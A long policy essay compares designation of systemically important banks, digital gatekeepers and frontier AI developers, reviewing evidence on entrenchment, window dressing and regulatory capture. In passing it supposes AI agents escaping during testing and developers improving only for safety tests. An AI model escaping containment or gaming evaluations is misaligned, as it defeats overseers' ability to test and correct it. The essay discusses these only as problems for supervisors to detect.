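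Some of the alternatives could work together. A court could break up a company under existing antitrust law while sector agencies dealt with harmful uses. Antitrust law applies to every industry, so it fits Dickinson's preference for general rules. Regulatory markets are harder to combine with the view that fewer developers are safer, because private regulators need many clients to stay independent of any one of them.

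## Whether designation restrains the designated firms or entrenches them

If designation restrains firms, they should become safer, or their markets more open, than they would have been without it. Critics who expect entrenchment predict that lenders will treat designation as a promise of rescue and charge the firms less interest. They also predict that customers will take it as a sign of official approval, and that only very large companies will be able to afford compliance.

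Designation can both restrain and entrench the same company. A bank can hold more capital because of its designation and also borrow more cheaply because of it. The useful studies compare designated firms with similar undesignated ones, because nearly all banks became safer after 2008 and tracking only the designated ones doesn't reveal much about the effect of designation. There are quite a few such studies of banks.

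### Banks after the first list

The Financial Stability Board (2021) evaluated the reforms for "too big to fail" banks, which required extra capital, closer supervision and plans for winding banks down. It concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and had benefited society overall. The board coordinated these reforms, so it was judging its own work. It also had to rely on indirect evidence, because few banks had gone through the new wind-down procedures.

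G-SIBs have doubled their capital ratios since 2011, according to the evaluation's headline finding, quoted in Advisor.ca's *Banking reforms have worked, FSB finds*. The draft version, the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), compares G-SIBs with other banks, using commercial data that do not reflect a stricter definition of capital introduced after the crisis. On those data, core capital was about 12% of risk-weighted assets in all groups of banks in 2011. By 2018 it had risen to about 16% at G-SIBs, but also at banks designated only by their own countries and at banks that faced only some of the rules.

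Banks outside all these groups raised their capital by less, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Other reforms raised capital at every kind of bank in the same years. The estimated chance of default fell from 0.9% to 0.6% for the G-SIBs and stayed at about 0.9% for the others, but that difference was not significant either. So designated banks clearly became safer, but it is much less clear how much designation contributed.

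The board looked for a funding advantage, meaning cheaper borrowing that a bank's own safety does not explain. This advantage rose sharply for systemically important banks during the crisis and fell after 2012, when the reforms began, but not clearly below its pre-crisis level. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Too big to fail* collects 106 estimates from 19 studies, which range from about zero to 3.5 percentage points.

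Even a slightly lower borrowing rate can outweigh the cost of a capital surcharge. Suppose a bank has €500 billion in risk-weighted assets, €1 trillion in debt and a surcharge of 2.5%, so it has to fund €12.5 billion with equity instead of debt. If equity costs five percentage points more a year than debt, the surcharge costs the bank €625 million a year. Designation would offset that cost if it led lenders to charge the bank about 0.06 percentage points less.

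None of the 106 estimates shows whether designation itself gives banks an advantage, because they measure the advantage of being systemically important, which giant banks had before they were listed. Share prices around the first official list, in November 2011, are a better test. *GSIB status and corporate lending* (Degryse, Mariathasan and Tang, 2020) reviews two such studies. One found no unusual movement, while the other found that the named banks' shares rose, which suggests that investors saw the label as a sign of protection. The Financial Stability Board, however, cites the second study as evidence that investors came to expect fewer bailouts, perhaps because that study also covers announcements of the rules themselves.

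### What designated banks did with their loans

Degryse and colleagues compared designated and undesignated banks in the year before and the year after the first list. Their sample was 81 large international banks that the authorities had at some point considered for designation. When both kinds of bank lent to the same company, the designated ones cut lending by about 6% more. For risky borrowers the cut was 8%.

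The *Financial Times* had leaked a partly accurate version of the list two years earlier. Banks that the leak had missed cut their lending to a given company or industry by 10–11%, while those it had named correctly cut theirs by only 3–5%. This difference is consistent with the label itself changing behaviour, since banks that had been expecting it should have reacted less when it came.

The banks that could expect the highest surcharges did not cut lending significantly more than undesignated ones, so Degryse and colleagues attribute the retreat from risky lending to stricter supervision rather than capital rules. That is plausible, but some of the retreat may have come from the euro area's debt crisis and a 2011 exercise that made many European banks raise their capital ratios, both of which fell in the same period.

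*GSIB Surcharges and Bank Lending* (Favara, Ivanov and Rezende, 2019) uses confidential Federal Reserve data on business loans of at least $1 million from 2014 to 2017, covering 34 banks, eight of them G-SIBs. Each additional percentage point of surcharge reduced a bank's loan commitments by about 4%, compared with other banks lending to the same company. The companies made up the difference by borrowing from less affected banks, and their investment did not fall.

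Favara and colleagues also found that banks with higher surcharges rated their borrowers as safer, which reduces the capital a bank needs. The study compared banks lending to the same company in the same year, so the company's actual risk was the same for each bank. Some of the reported drop in risk therefore probably didn't reflect safer lending.

Studies over longer periods find smaller effects on lending. Violon, Durant and Toader (2020) found that designated banks grew more slowly and faced pressure on their return on equity, but their lending was not harmed. Behn and Schramm, in *The impact of G-SIB identification on bank lending*, found no change in total credit but a clear shift towards less risky loans. The designated banks had also charged borrowers less than other banks did, and that gap narrowed, which Behn and Schramm take as indirect evidence that the funding advantage shrank.

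These results mostly suggest that designation restrains firms. According to CORE Econ, the largest systemic banks have also lost market share in lending, the opposite of what we would expect if designation entrenched them. But smaller banks and non-banks took over some of that lending, and the Financial Stability Board acknowledges that some of the risk may have moved to non-banks, which are often supervised more lightly.

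Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, argued that too-big-to-fail banks were still a problem. The gaps Hellwig lists include the difficulty of winding down a bank with important operations in several countries, uncertainty about who would fund it meanwhile, and politics. In March 2023 Credit Suisse, which had been on every list of systemically important banks since 2011, lost its customers' confidence. The Swiss authorities had a wind-down plan but instead arranged a takeover by UBS, which left Switzerland with one giant bank instead of two. They supported the takeover with emergency central bank loans and a state guarantee against some losses. Credit Suisse's shareholders lost most of their money and holders of one class of its bonds lost all of it, but ordinary lenders were protected.

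### Smaller on 31 December

Banks can also lower their scores without becoming safer. Privately traded derivatives count for one-fifteenth of the G-SIB score, so a bank with 6% of the sample's total gets 600 / 15 = 40 points for them. If it cuts its derivatives by a fifth for the last days of December, its score falls by 8 points. A bank with 235 points and €500 billion in risk-weighted assets would then drop into a lower bucket and need €2.5 billion less equity. A bank with 300 points would get no reduction because it would stay in the same bucket.

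In *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) used this difference in motive to study 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022, comparing those close to a threshold with the rest. Before the surcharges took effect in 2016, the two groups behaved similarly at year-end. Afterwards, banks near a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more. They estimate that the rules cause a year-end drop of about €30 trillion in the face value of these contracts, which is about 5% of the world total and half of the total December decline.

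Other research agrees. Pliszka and Schlam of the German central bank found that G-SIBs reduce the relevant exposures at the end of the year by about twice as much as other banks do, then reverse the cuts early in the new year (*Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior*, abstract in himaginary (2025), *G-SIBsはウィンドウ・ドレッシング行動を取っているか*). Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik estimated that window dressing lowered capital requirements for up to 13 EU banks between 2014 and 2020 and let three avoid designation altogether (*Is window dressing by banks systemically important*, as reported by Naylor and colleagues).

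The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB scores and window dressing* questions this evidence. The group represents the largest American banks, which would have to measure their indicators daily under proposals to stop window dressing. Its doubts carry less weight against Naylor and colleagues than they would against a simple comparison of December with November. Business slows over the holidays anyway, but that does not explain why banks near a threshold began to cut more after 2016.

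Because the score is relative, banks that shrink their balance sheets for a night raise the other banks' scores. The ECB (2023) warns that this helps some banks at the expense of others and may distort competition. Banks with large trading businesses can shrink most easily, so a bank that mostly makes ordinary loans may face a higher surcharge as a result.

### GE Capital

GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, is the best example of a company that seems to have shrunk to escape a designation. The US council for financial stability designated it in July 2013. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would cut GE Capital's assets from $363 billion to about $90 billion (Braithwaite, Jopson and Chon, 2015, *GE Capital succumbs to changing regulatory climate*). In March 2016 GE Capital asked the council to lift the designation.

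The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) agreed three months later. In 2013 it had worried most about GE Capital's $43 billion in commercial paper, short-term borrowing that investors could stop renewing within weeks. By 2016 the company had moved away from such funding and cut its total assets by more than half. A supervisor would want these changes, and GE had announced the asset sales three months before the Federal Reserve's July 2015 final order setting stricter standards for GE Capital.

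There are other explanations for GE's decision to sell its finance businesses. GE said that large finance companies without deposits were finding it harder to earn acceptable returns, partly because of regulation but also because investors remembered 2008. Buyers were paying good prices in 2015, and GE's executives had seen signs that the businesses were worth more to other owners. The finance arm had also been shrinking for years. Huffington Post's *General Electric Hands Dodd-Frank Its Biggest Victory Yet* (2015) puts its size at $538 billion in 2008, so a third of it had gone before GE announced the sale.

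In American Banker's *With GE Capital Wind-Down, Regulators Notch a Big Win*, financial consultant Karen Petrou said it would have been "very expensive" for GE to remain under the stricter rules. Designation probably made GE sell sooner and sell more, but nobody knows how much more because there is no similar undesignated company to compare it with.

The case is stronger evidence against entrenchment. A company that valued the label as a promise of rescue would have tried to keep it. GE's shares rose 10.8% on news of the sales, according to Euromoney's *Financial institutions*. GE Capital's bonds also rose in value, but that was because GE promised to repay them.

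Selling a business does not remove its risks, though. Wells Fargo and the investment firm Blackstone bought property assets from GE Capital, and Goldman Sachs took over deposits from GE Capital's American bank. The parts that went to Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs stayed under close supervision because both firms are G-SIBs, but Blackstone has never had such a designation.

### Fines and results under the Digital Markets Act

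In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users either pay or agree to let it combine their data. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting developers on its Play Store (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). That is the largest total for any company under the Digital Markets Act, according to South China Morning Post's *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury* (2026).

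The fine is still small for Google. Trunzik (2026), in *EU-Rekordstrafen*, calculates that it equals 0.25% of the company's yearly revenue (a fortieth of the maximum fine) and 0.76% of its yearly profit of about €117 billion. If favouring its own services raised that profit by 1%, Google would earn back the fine in about nine months.

The threat of further penalties matters more than the original fine. *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports that Google had 60 days to comply or face periodic payments. The Act allows up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For Google, that maximum is almost €50 million a day, so payments at that rate would exceed the original fine in under three weeks.

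Fines, compliance reports and new settings menus show only that the law has produced activity. Signs of a contestable market would include customers moving to rivals, lower commissions, and new companies that survive, but there is much less information about these.

Browsers are one of the few markets with data on whether designation changes what users choose. After Apple introduced a new choice screen for iPhone users in the EU in March 2024, several small browser makers reported a jump in installations. That is a real change in behaviour, but most of the reports came from the companies that gained, and a small browser can grow fast without threatening the leader. If a browser with 1% of users doubles in size at the expense of a leader with 90%, the leader still has 89%. It would also help to know how many people were still using the new browser a few months later.

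The duty to open messaging services has achieved less so far. Meta announced in November 2025 that WhatsApp users in Europe could exchange messages with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, which have many more users, had already declined to connect, partly over privacy concerns, so Meta can comply fully and lose hardly any customers.

Some effects have been unwelcome. Apple kept its set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, about five months after the American launch, and blamed the interoperability rules. Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) lists delayed features and unclear benefits alongside fines in its headline on the Act's record. Delays hurt users, but it is hard to tell whether the law required this one, and a gatekeeper that dislikes a rule has a motive to turn its customers against it.

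Google makes a similar complaint about search. It told Rao that when it removed direct travel-booking links to comply with the Act, bookings fell sharply and the affected countries lost tourism revenue. Google did not count bookings that moved to other websites, including rivals that the Act is supposed to help. But a hotel that now pays commission to a booking website instead of getting a free link from Google is worse off, even if the market has more competitors.

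The Commission's April review counted new opportunities for businesses and more control for users as successes, but businesses can gain opportunities without winning customers. To show that markets have become more contestable, the Commission would need to compare prices and market shares for each service in the EU with those in similar countries without such a law.

### Who can afford the duties

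Compliance costs sometimes favour smaller companies. A bank's surcharge is a percentage of its assets and rises with its score, so it works like a tax on size. The Digital Markets Act exempts companies below its thresholds, except the few that the Commission designates after an investigation. Smaller rivals of Google or JPMorgan Chase therefore gain a cost advantage, which is consistent with the shift of loans to undesignated banks.

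By contrast, duties to test and document a model weigh more heavily on smaller developers, because the cost of compliance depends little on how many customers the model has. If compliance cost $5 million per model, it would add more than a third to the cost of a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is about $14 million at the chip prices used earlier to estimate training costs. It would add less than 1% to the cost of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is about $700 million. The argument about barriers to entry is most convincing here, because the EU's tier has no exemption for small companies.

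A new developer can avoid the cost of designation by staying just below the threshold. That would protect the companies already above it from a competitor of the same size, although the threshold limits developers less each year as training methods improve. California's revenue threshold exempts most newcomers from the state's most extensive duties.

Companies' reactions to designation are a useful clue about who benefits. MetLife sued to lose its designation and GE Capital sold most of its business. Apple and Meta fought theirs in court, and Amazon objects to having its cloud business designated. They evidently expected designation to harm them more than it helped. By contrast, AI companies have shown interest in joining the EU's scheme for critical suppliers to banks. Entrenchment seems most likely where the duties are light and the status is valuable, as in that scheme.

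### AI models after four months

Four months into enforcement of the AI Act's top tier, outsiders cannot tell how many accidents the rules have prevented, or whether developers would have run the same tests anyway. Several developers had published safety policies years before the law required any. Outsiders can see that the AI Office has sent requests for information, which companies have signed the Code of Practice, and which models are on sale in Europe.

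Counting incidents could even mislead. California alleges more than 80 incidents at OpenAI, of which the company disclosed 27. If a reporting duty had revealed them all, the number of known incidents would have tripled without any increase in danger. A later fall in the number could mean that safeguards had improved or that companies had learned to define incidents more narrowly.

It is also hard to tell from market shares whether designation restrains firms or entrenches them. Anthropic grew from a small challenger into one of the largest developers before enforcement began, for reasons that had little to do with the EU. If the same few companies lead in 2028, supporters of the entrenchment view could blame the rules, but the cost of chips might explain it just as well.

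Evidence from banking suggests that supervision can make firms more cautious, which is encouraging for AI, and that customers then go elsewhere. For loans, that shift is fairly harmless, because ten small banks that each take a tenth of a risky business endanger the system less than one giant bank does. But a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous when a small developer offers it. The EU's tier also covers small developers, so switching to one does not in itself avoid supervision, but a developer that reaches the same capability with less compute may still fall outside the tier.

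The benefit of cheaper borrowing applies less well to AI developers, because no government has yet rescued one. That could change if lawmakers designated developers as systemically important in the financial sense. Under the AI Act, customers are more likely than lenders to treat the systemic-risk tier as a mark of status.

Experience with gatekeepers applies most directly where the duties are the same, as with Google's obligation to open Android to other companies' assistants. In messaging, access alone did not bring in the main rivals. The same could happen with assistants, but they may do better because their developers want access to phones and several already have millions of users.

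### A test for AI developers

Researchers could study how designation affects banks by comparing designated banks with the dozens of large ones that were never designated. AI has no similar comparison group, because all the leading developers have models in the EU's top tier. Comparing them with much smaller developers would mostly measure the effect of having more money.

A change in the threshold would allow a better test. Suppose the Commission raised it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. Developers whose largest models fall between the two figures would leave the tier, while those with larger models would stay. Researchers could then compare how each group changed, as they did with banks:

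| What to measure | Result if the tier restrains developers | Result if the tier entrenches them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests, run by the same outsiders on both groups | Developers that leave do worse than before, relative to those that stay | No difference between the groups |
| Business customers | Little movement | Some move from developers that leave to those that stay |
| Interest rates on new debt | Little change | Rise for developers that leave |
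| New developers with models between the two thresholds | About as many as before | More than before |

The first row tests whether designation restrains firms and the others test whether it entrenches them, so the results could support both conclusions. Some of the safety tests would have to be ones that developers could not prepare for. Otherwise, the companies might improve only for the test, as banks lower their systemic-importance scores for the 31 December reporting date.

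Such a study would have only a handful of companies in each group, so one scandal or one very successful product could swamp the result. The Commission would also be most likely to raise the threshold once models just above it seemed harmless, so safety tests might find little difference regardless of the rules' effect. Researchers would need at least a year of results from before the change, including from developers about to leave the tier. The AI Office can test those developers' models only while they are still in the tier.

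## Whether close supervision leads to capture by the firms

A designation achieves little if the supervisor is reluctant to enforce it. Critics of close supervision expect officials to become reluctant, because those who deal with the same few rich companies for years may end up serving them instead of the public. The best evidence, from American bank examiners, supports simple versions of this fear less than one might expect. Researchers studying AI have mostly looked at how companies influence the writing of rules, because the EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August.

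### How companies capture a supervisor

The oldest explanation for capture is lobbying and favours. Dickinson quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry can offer politicians money and votes, and in return it may get rules that keep competitors out. Dickinson also cites the economist Mancur Olson on why the public rarely stops this. Suppose that weakening a rule would save five AI developers $200 million a year each and cost 100 million users $10 each. Gains and losses both total $1 billion, but few users would fight over $10, while each developer has good reason to hire lobbyists.

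Supervisors also depend on companies for information. A developer knows which tests its model failed and how its agents behaved during training. It can shape an official's view without lying, for example by answering only the exact question asked, or by sending so much technical detail that the official relies on the company's summary. An official who relied on OpenAI's public disclosures would have known of only about a third of the incidents that California alleges.

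Hiring between regulators and companies, known as the revolving door, could also weaken enforcement, though the direction of the effect is not obvious. An examiner who hopes to work at a bank may not want to annoy it, and one who used to work there may be lenient with former colleagues. But an ambitious examiner might impress future employers by being thorough and hard to fool.

A shared outlook is harder to detect. Officials and executives may have similar training and go to the same conferences, and officials may come to see the company's view of what is reasonable as common sense. As Ball notes, capture need not be corrupt. Such an official may sincerely believe that a lenient decision is right.

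Supervising only a few firms makes some of the risks of capture worse. Five developers can agree on a common position in one phone call, while a thousand would have trouble getting everyone to pay for the lobbying. An official who falls out with one of the five may also lose access to much of the available information about frontier models.

On the other hand, five companies are easy to compare. If four of them report that agents escaped during testing and the fifth reports nothing, the supervisor knows whom to question. Rivals also object to each other's favours and proposals, as Microsoft did over Google's cloud and Anthropic did over OpenAI's perplexity limits. This rivalry protects the public when the companies' interests conflict, but not against a weak rule that suits all five.

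### Telling capture from honest agreement

A rule that a company likes may still be a good rule. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), wanted a test to distinguish such rules from regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts Carpenter's version of the test for AI. Under this test, anyone claiming capture must show that a policy goes against the public interest and that the industry's influence on policymakers produced it through an identifiable channel.

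Suppose a developer complains about a safety test and the AI Office drops it. This is capture only if the test was useful and the office dropped it because of the developer's influence. If the test measured nothing useful, dropping it was sensible. If the test was useful but the office dropped it because nobody there was qualified to run it, the decision was bad but was not capture.

Capture is hard to identify because people disagree about what is in the public interest. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, who named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. A light rule may look like a success to someone who cares most about innovation and like capture to someone worried about accidents.

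*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to apply such labels consistently. The researchers defined 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, with two readers per article. Before discussing their answers, the two readers found exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. After discussion, they settled on 249 instances.

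Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much of it occurs. A quarter of its articles came from a collection chosen because it dealt with capture. One of their mechanisms of capture is a government adopting the industry's framing, but officials could also adopt it because they found the argument convincing.

### Two examiners for the same bank

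In the 1990s, American law began to let state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the two groups of examiners. Such a comparison is normally unreliable because a weak bank may pick a lenient supervisor, but here the schedule determined who examined the bank. A state-chartered bank in good condition had a federal examination one time and a state examination the next, usually 12 or 18 months later. Both examiners applied the same rules and scored the bank from 1 (best) to 5.

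Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners. Between 1996 and 2010 they made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of those to a score of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal decisions. The gap was widest in ratings of bank management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital, and earned lower returns, after federal examinations. States with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures. A bank was 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later when the gap between its federal and state scores was one standard deviation larger. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove that leniency caused the trouble, but it is consistent with lenient examiners delaying action.

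The reasons for the leniency do not fit simple capture. Unemployment explained the most. When it rose by one standard deviation in a state, the gap between state and federal examiners widened by about half, probably because state officials were afraid of reducing jobs and lending in their state. States that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. Measures of political corruption explained almost nothing. Examiners in lenient states were less likely to move to jobs in finance, which seems to be the opposite of what a revolving-door explanation would predict.

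The 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, sent comments on that draft. The 2013 version instead reports no support for corruption as an explanation. Both versions compare state examiners with federal ones, so they would miss any capture that affected the two groups equally.

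The banks in the study were mostly small, with average assets of about $100 million to $160 million when the data begin, and the rotation excluded large ones. Even within this group, state examiners were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal examiners, towards a bank one standard deviation larger. This is the study's most worrying result for supervising dominant AI firms. Larger banks pay higher fees to state supervisors, which suggests capture, but they also employ more people and are harder to understand, which could also explain the leniency.

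Later researchers have built on the design. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the same rotation to study strict supervision during the 2008 financial crisis.

### Examiners who leave for banks

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied the revolving door more directly. They collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for an American bank regulator. They compared moves between regulators and the private sector with the number of severe enforcement orders, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice.

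More regulators left for the private sector in periods of intense enforcement, and even more people joined the regulatory agencies. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, fewer of them should get hired when enforcement is strict. Lucca and colleagues suggest a different motive, which they call "regulatory schooling", in which officials learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to companies that have to follow them.

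An official who expects to profit from complicated rules has a reason to write them, and such rules would favour large companies. Developers will be very keen to hire the people who write the first AI testing standards. A standard that only its writers can interpret would help their careers and put a new laboratory without a legal department at a disadvantage.

Lucca and colleagues admit that their test is rough. A few corrupt deals could go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary job moves, and the number of enforcement orders does not measure how complicated the rules are. The CVs also come only from people who chose to put them online. The study is decent evidence against the claim that job offers generally make regulators lenient, but it can't show that any individual official acted properly.

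### Deference at the New York Fed

Neither study examines supervision inside a giant bank, where government examiners may work all year. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest banks, commissioned a confidential review of what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, led the review.

According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim reported that a number of people thought "excessive deference to banks" had made supervisors look for problems less aggressively and fail to follow them up forcefully. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused.

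The report also described how this could happen without favours. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes the report's finding that examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their work and often thought a "non-confrontational style" would help. An examiner who needs a banker's cooperation to get documents has a practical reason to be polite, and politeness can turn into reluctance to demand changes.

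Beim collected opinions after a disaster and had no comparison group. He also blamed a culture that was too cautious to respond quickly to new problems, which could weaken supervision even if the banks had no influence. So the report falls short of Carpenter's standard. But it covers the arrangement most similar to some proposals for AI, such as the standing team of examiners that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants. In such a plan, examiners' deference to the firms deserves more attention than bribery.

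### What AI policy experts saw in 2024

The interviews by Wei and colleagues are the most detailed study of how AI companies try to influence American policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models at the time. The interviewees looked at a list of possible channels of influence and said which ones mattered most:

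| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research or supplying the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' respect for famous executives and technical experts | 7 |
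| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda by keeping the discussion technical. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military over its own statistics, which the military always knows better. Companies can also promote their own voluntary policies as the natural starting point for a law.

The number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered then, but several expected it to grow once regulations existed. Some companies also paid for technically trained staff to work in government.

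Yet most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. In Stigler's classic account, by contrast, established companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three people discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

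The sample was small and not random, and a count of interviews measures how many people found a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The interviews also predate any enforcement of rules for general-purpose AI, so we can learn from them whom legislators were listening to in early 2024, but not whether a supervisor would later hesitate to order a model off the market.

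### Who brings evidence to regulators

If companies captured regulators by overwhelming them with technical material, one might expect to see it in the companies' official comments on proposed rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by counting the sources cited in each of 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI.

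In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between how often businesses and other commenters cited their own work, though they had also expected businesses to do so more, as studies of the food industry had found. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. Only ten of these were businesses, while thirteen were civil society groups and nine were universities.

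These results count against the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture, but they are much weaker evidence about influence overall. A company with good access to officials may not need footnotes in its written comments, because it can explain its position in a meeting. The researchers also left out attachments such as appended reports, so a company that put its evidence there would seem to have offered less than it did. They did not measure whether any comment changed a rule.

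A regulator can mention a comment without being influenced by it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may acknowledge a comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

### The EU code and the companies' blueprints

Companies had plenty of access while the EU was writing its AI rules. Wei and colleagues report that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission had in 2023 were with industry. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, took a stake in the developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption that would have helped it. People interviewed for the study also described attempts to widen the exemption for open models and to raise the compute threshold. This lobbying did not fully succeed, since the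 final Act exempts open models only in part.

Independent experts then drafted the Code of Practice, with industry taking part. Birhane and colleagues say the draft became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. The published code's four compulsory risks do not include discrimination or loss of privacy. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, so the law alone does not explain the omission.

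That makes industry influence a plausible explanation, but the weakening of the drafts doesn't prove it. The drafters may have thought that other laws already dealt with discrimination, or that companies could not test for it reliably. A better test would be to compare each change between drafts with what companies had asked for and with the drafters' stated reasons. Meta's refusal to sign the final code suggests that at least one large developer did not get what it wanted.

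OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are openly setting the agenda by publishing blueprints for an American federal law. This is better than a private meeting because anyone can criticise a published plan, but a busy legislator may still start from the company's text and argue only about details.

The companies can fairly reply that they may sincerely support rules that also suit them. A developer that already pays to test for biological-weapons risks benefits when the law makes its competitors pay too, and so does the public if the tests work. One of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought some companies really wanted to put public safety first. Another suspected that large companies want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force everyone else to do the same.

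A company's motives are hard to check, but one can check which of its current practices its blueprint would change. If the blueprint would change none, a law based on it would add nothing to that company's own safety, even if the company is sincere. It also helps to know what the company says elsewhere, since Wei and colleagues cite reports that many firms support regulation in public and resist it in private.

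### Evidence for the safeguards

Cooling-off periods make officials wait before joining a company they supervised. Sheila Bair, who led the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the financial crisis, wanted a lifetime ban, according to PBS. The bank studies offer little support for going that far, since job moves were more common when enforcement was strict and less common in lenient states. A ban would also make it harder to recruit officials. Of the people who joined a bank regulator in 1988, 88% stayed in regulation for at least three years, but only 64% of those who joined in 2008 did. In Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, Lucca and colleagues warn that limits on job moves could make this worse. A short cooling-off period for senior officials moving to a company they directly supervised seems a reasonable compromise, though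 none of these studies tests one.

Publishing lists of meetings takes little effort, and it makes it possible to calculate that industry had 77% of those meetings in Brussels. But most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough, and one expected lists of meetings to help only slightly. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports a stronger idea from campaigns against industries such as tobacco: binding rules for contact between government and companies. A complete ban on private contact would not work for AI supervision, because an inspector sometimes has to discuss a security flaw privately before anyone has fixed it.

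Moving examiners between companies should weaken personal ties. The study by Agarwal and colleagues doesn't test this, because it covers agencies taking turns, not individual examiners. A supervisor told Beim that capture set in within three weeks; if so, a move every few years would come far too late. Experience also has value, since states with more experienced examiners were stricter. An examiner who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic could at least compare the two. American regulators had a plan to stop examiners from growing too close to banks, but it was abandoned under President Trump.

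A public advocate is someone paid to argue the public's side before a regulator. Wei and colleagues include advocates among the safeguards that researchers recommend, but do not test how well one would work in AI. The public comments suggest that universities and civil society groups already have evidence to offer, so money might be best spent on bringing them into discussions before a first draft sets the terms. An advocate would also need access to some confidential test results, to avoid relying only on what the companies make public.

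Independent evaluators can reduce a supervisor's dependence on a company's own tests. Several interviewees doubted that today's evaluators are independent enough, because they may need the industry's business and go to the same events as people who work in it. The financial dependence is easier to fix than the social ties. A supervisor could charge every developer a fee, choose the evaluator itself, and pay it from the pooled fees, so that no evaluator would lose income by upsetting a developer. The AI Act already lets the Commission appoint experts to test a model.

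The evidence is strongest for having more than one supervisor, provided that they examine the firm at the same time. Many American banks used to have a federal examination every year. After their examiners began to take turns, these banks got better scores and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as leniency, assuming that the stricter examiner had prevailed when both were present.

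Two supervisors can also obstruct each other. Congressional investigators largely blamed the failure of Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history, on delays caused by inconsistent oversight from two agencies. Companies may also try to choose their supervisor. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal regulator in 2007, after its previous ones had become more critical. Each supervisor therefore needs the power to act alone, and the company must not be able to choose between them. OpenAI is roughly in this position now, since the European Commission and California's attorney general can each act against it without the other's permission.

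### Designs that leave less to negotiate

Companies have less to gain from friendly officials when the law settles more in advance. The existing regimes and proposals differ a good deal in how much they leave to private discussion:

| Regime | Choosing whom to designate | Deciding what they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Global banking rules | Published formula, which supervisors can override with documented reasons | Fixed capital surcharge, but examiners settle much else in private |
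| EU Digital Markets Act | Thresholds in the law, or a market investigation | One list of duties for everyone, with details sometimes set after consultation |
| UK strategic market status | Investigation and judgement | Separate requirements for each company after public consultation |
| EU AI Act, top tier | Compute threshold, or a Commission decision | Each company writes its own safety framework and may negotiate binding commitments |
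| US council's 2026 proposal for non-banks | Judgement, after up to 180 days for the company to remove the risk | Stricter standards from the Federal Reserve |

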